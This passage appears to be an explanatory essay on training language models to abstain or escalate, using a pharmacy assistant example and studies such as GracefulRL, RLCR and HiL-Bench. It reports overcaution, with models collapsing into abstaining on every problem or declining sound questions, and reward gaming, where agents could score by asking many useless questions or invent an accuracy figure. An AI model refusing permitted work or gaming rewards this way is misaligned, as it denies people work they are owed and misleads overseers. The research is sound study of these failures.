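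The logarithm also changes what the model should do below the threshold. Suppose the pharmacy sets c to 0.75 and trains the assistant on many messages like the one about the white pill, where its chance p of being right is at most 55%. The ordinary objective is highest when the assistant hands over all of them. The logarithmic objective is highest when it acts on a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of them, which is 0.25/0.45, or 56%. Acting on some of these messages keeps the assistant practising, but a pharmacy that wanted the cost-minimising rule would have to enforce it separately after training.

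### Results on mathematics and Minesweeper

The researchers trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. Each model learned five levels of caution at once. A sentence at the end of each problem specified the level, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" for c = 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8.

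The clearest result comes from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at c = 0 to 8.9% at the most cautious setting, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model always gave an answer at c = 0, its success rate was about 21% at that setting and about 18% at the most cautious one. On that assumption, the share of its answers that were right rose from about a fifth to about two thirds.

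The number of needless deferrals depends on how many tasks are too hard for the model. Most AIME problems were too hard, so nearly all the extra fallbacks replaced errors, but the model also lost about 15% of its successes. If the pharmacy assistant lost the same share of the 980 messages a day that it can handle, it would hand over about 145 of them unnecessarily. The number would probably be lower, because refills are easier than competition mathematics, but we can't tell from the AIME result how much lower.

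With RLOO and c at 0.4, the smaller model was abstaining on every training problem by the end, whereas with GracefulRL it solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%. The researchers also tried keeping the fallback reward below the model's current success rate, to prevent an early collapse into abstention, but this led the larger model to answer too often instead. It learned to abstain on about 30% of the problems, but its abstention rate then dropped abruptly, and by the end it answered nearly everything and was wrong about 57% of the time.

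In Minesweeper, rewarding the model for surviving with the board unfinished also helped it win more often when c = 0.5. It cleared 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model that learned from success alone. The researchers suspect that safer play leads to positions that are easier to win from. At c = 0.25, however, the model cleared slightly fewer boards than the one that learned from success alone.

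### Does the skill carry over to ill-posed questions?

Competition problems have answers even when a model can't solve them, so the researchers tested whether the caution carried over to unanswerable questions. They gave the larger model 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues. The model's F1 score for abstaining, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590.

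This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had simply become readier to say "I don't know" would also have improved its score. Since 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained on every question would have a precision of 44.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.62. The cautious setting scored only slightly higher than that, and the ordinary model scored lower.

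According to the paper, its model abstains in the same way when a question is sound but too hard and when nobody could answer it. The test does not distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show that practice on hard problems teaches a model to recognise ill-posed ones. This matters more than the score for the pharmacy, because an assistant can get from the morphine message to "cancel" without difficult reasoning.

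### Rewarding good questions

When an agent escalates, it has to ask for the right thing as well as stop. Trinh and colleagues trained this skill in Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, using HiL-Bench, their collection of tasks with missing or contradictory information. They trained one version on 120 coding tasks and another on 120 database tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds.

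During training, the model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had found. It earned no reward for completing the task. The researchers did not use Ask-F1, their combined score for precision and recall, as the reward because it arrives only at the end of a task and so gives the model little indication of which questions helped.

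Both versions asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer useless questions and completed more of the new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved questions about code, and training on code improved questions about databases, though each helped less than training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. The higher precision supports this, since asking more questions would not by itself raise precision. But the model may also have learned to phrase questions specifically enough for the simulated colleague to accept. With 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the completion rate by more than three percentage points.

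The reward is also generous to agents that ask too much. If a question has probability q of being useful, the reward for that question averages

0.3 × q − 0.1 × (1 − q)

which is positive whenever q is above 25%. The reward for coverage lowers the bar further. A task has 3.8 gaps on average, so finding one adds about 0.27 at the end, and the break-even point falls to about 15%. In a task with four gaps, an agent could find them all, ask 22 useless questions as well and still score no worse than an agent that asked nothing. A colleague who had to answer 26 questions might disagree.

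Every training task contained gaps, so the model never practised on a task where it should ask no questions. The reward could also discourage an agent from reporting a category breakdown, because the simulated colleague would probably treat the report as an irrelevant question, which carries a penalty of 0.1.

### Teaching the cost rule

A developer can also tell the model how to weigh wrong actions against escalations, instead of leaving it to learn this from rewards. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first tried this with prompts. They told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. They scored each decision against that threshold. The prompts also included an estimate of how reliable the model's prediction was.

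| Model | No instruction on costs | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Telling the smaller model the costs barely helped unless it was also allowed to reason about them. So it was trained on worked examples that showed how to subtract the stated accuracy from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The examples used cost ratios from 2 to 50.

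After this training, the model made the right decision almost every time, even under reworded instructions and on predictions about films, which the examples had not covered.

The researchers then removed the accuracy estimate from the prompt. The model went through the same steps but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its decisions were right about 84% of the time. That average overstates how well the model did, because at some cost ratios any figure in that range produces the same decision. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so the model escalates, and at a ratio of 2, the threshold is 50%, so it acts. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the decision depends on the invented figure, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

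The training taught the model how to use a probability but not how to estimate one. Given the morphine message and the classifier's 94%, the model would calculate an error rate of 6%, multiply it by four to get 0.24, and cancel the prescription.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Calibration rewards try to supply the missing probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model state its confidence q along with each answer. Their method, RLCR, gives it a reward of

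1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

For the white pill, an assistant that honestly states 55% confidence earns 0.30 on average, while one that states 94% earns only 0.15. In general, a model earns the most by honestly stating its probability p of being right, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing its best answer. Giving an answer it knows to be wrong and truthfully stating 0% confidence earns nothing.

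The test used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed to create uncertainty. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR reduced the gap to 3 points and hardly changed accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with ordinary training. An assistant whose confidence is off by 21 points on unfamiliar material will still misjudge many handovers.

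RLCR avoids the collapse seen in the maze because the model always has to answer, so it keeps practising. After training, the owner can choose an escalation threshold and change it without retraining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why a reward for abstaining can stop training from making progress, and proposes a fix that resembles RLCR.

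*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* compares the two approaches directly. GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer errors than RLCR with a threshold, at both model sizes. On AIME, the RLCR model's accuracy peaked partway through training and then fell, while its calibration kept improving. The smaller RLCR model used only three confidence levels, 0%, 10% and 20%, which left few options for setting a threshold. But GracefulRL's inventors ran the test, and only on mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. It aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

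Calibration rewards are limited because a single confidence score describes only one answer. In Minesweeper, a player has to decide after each move whether the next is worth the risk. An agent that changes records and sends messages has to make the same decision after each action.

### What counts as a mistake

GracefulRL needs no labels showing when to fall back, so it takes little work to apply. But like RLCR, it needs something to mark each attempt as a success or an error. In mathematics, a program can do this by comparing the answer with the right one. If the pharmacy's software counted every completed cancellation as a success, including that of the dead mother's morphine, both methods would train the assistant to cancel more confidently.

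The methods could help if a pharmacist marked all three actions as errors for such messages. RLCR would then teach the assistant to state low confidence on similar messages, and GracefulRL would teach it to hand them over. Finding enough examples is the hard part, because if one message in 1,000 is a category breakdown, a pharmacist would have to read about 100,000 messages to find 100.

### Safeguards against excessive deferral

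Four safeguards could keep a trained agent from handing over too much. Researchers have tried versions of them on hard problems, missing information and unanswerable questions. None of these studies tests a case like the morphine message, though the work on paired examples comes closest.

Training should penalise each question according to the time it takes a person to answer. If a useful question earns a reward of b and a useless one incurs a penalty of k, asking is worthwhile when the chance of being useful is above k/(b + k). In HiL-Bench, a useful question earns about 0.57 once coverage is counted, so putting the break-even point at 50% would require raising the penalty for a useless one from 0.1 to about 0.57. The training should also include tasks that need no questions. For breakdowns, a person has to judge whether the handover was useful, because a list of known gaps can't include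 problems nobody foresaw.

**Paired examples.** If every training message that mentions a death ends in a handover, the assistant may learn to hand over whenever it sees the word "died". Training on pairs of messages that are as similar as possible, but differ in whether an action fits the situation, makes that shortcut unreliable.

| Message | Record | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "My mother died last night. Please cancel her morphine, the nurse took back what was left." | Active prescription | Cancel |
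| "My mother died last night and her morphine is still in the fridge." | Active prescription | Hand over |
| "Refill my sleeping tablets, I finished the box last night." | A month's supply, 30 days ago | Refill |
| "Refill my sleeping tablets, I finished the box last night." | A month's supply, three days ago | Hand over at once |

Song and colleagues did something similar in mathematics. They used a language model to make solvable problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact or the question itself, and replaced 10% of the training problems with the results. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know" to a solvable problem.

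One model, Qwen2.5-7B, then declined 73% of new spoiled problems, up from 1% after ordinary training. It also declined 94% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are not about mathematics. Its accuracy fell by two points on school problems and by eight points on problems from a harder competition. Raising the share of spoiled problems to 50% lowered its average accuracy on sound problems from about 55% to 45%. A smaller model learned almost nothing from the 10% mix and needed a 30% mix.

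The SelfAware result doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a model that declined every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%. Song and colleagues did not measure how often the model declined answerable factual questions. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training examples and found that about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable. Those that still had an answer taught the model to decline sound questions.

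The published refusal rates include no separate figure for problems whose question was deleted, which are the closest to the morphine message. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a small model for correctly explaining what stops it from answering. A pharmacist could use such an explanation, but the questions in that study, too, mostly lack the information needed to answer them.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A pharmacy could then set a higher threshold for questions about opioids than for questions about vitamins. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. When t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. When t is 75%, it loses 3 by this formula, although the paper prints 2.

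A stated threshold lets one model serve different needs, and testers can check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises. GracefulRL's five sentences express the threshold in words. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for stopping as a setting that controls how often a model abstains. None of these settings changes which cases the model rates as risky, so they would not help it distinguish the morphine message from routine cancellations.

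**A pharmacy should count needless and missed handovers separately.** A single score can hide either error. An assistant that never handed anything over would make the right choice on 980 of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily messages, or 98%. In Minesweeper, the model trained with RLOO at c = 0.5 had the best error rate because it never hit a mine, but it never cleared a board either. The pharmacy should also list missed breakdowns on their own, because recall gives every missed handover the same weight. With 20 messages a day that need a pharmacist, missing the morphine message lowers recall by five points, the same as missing the white pill.
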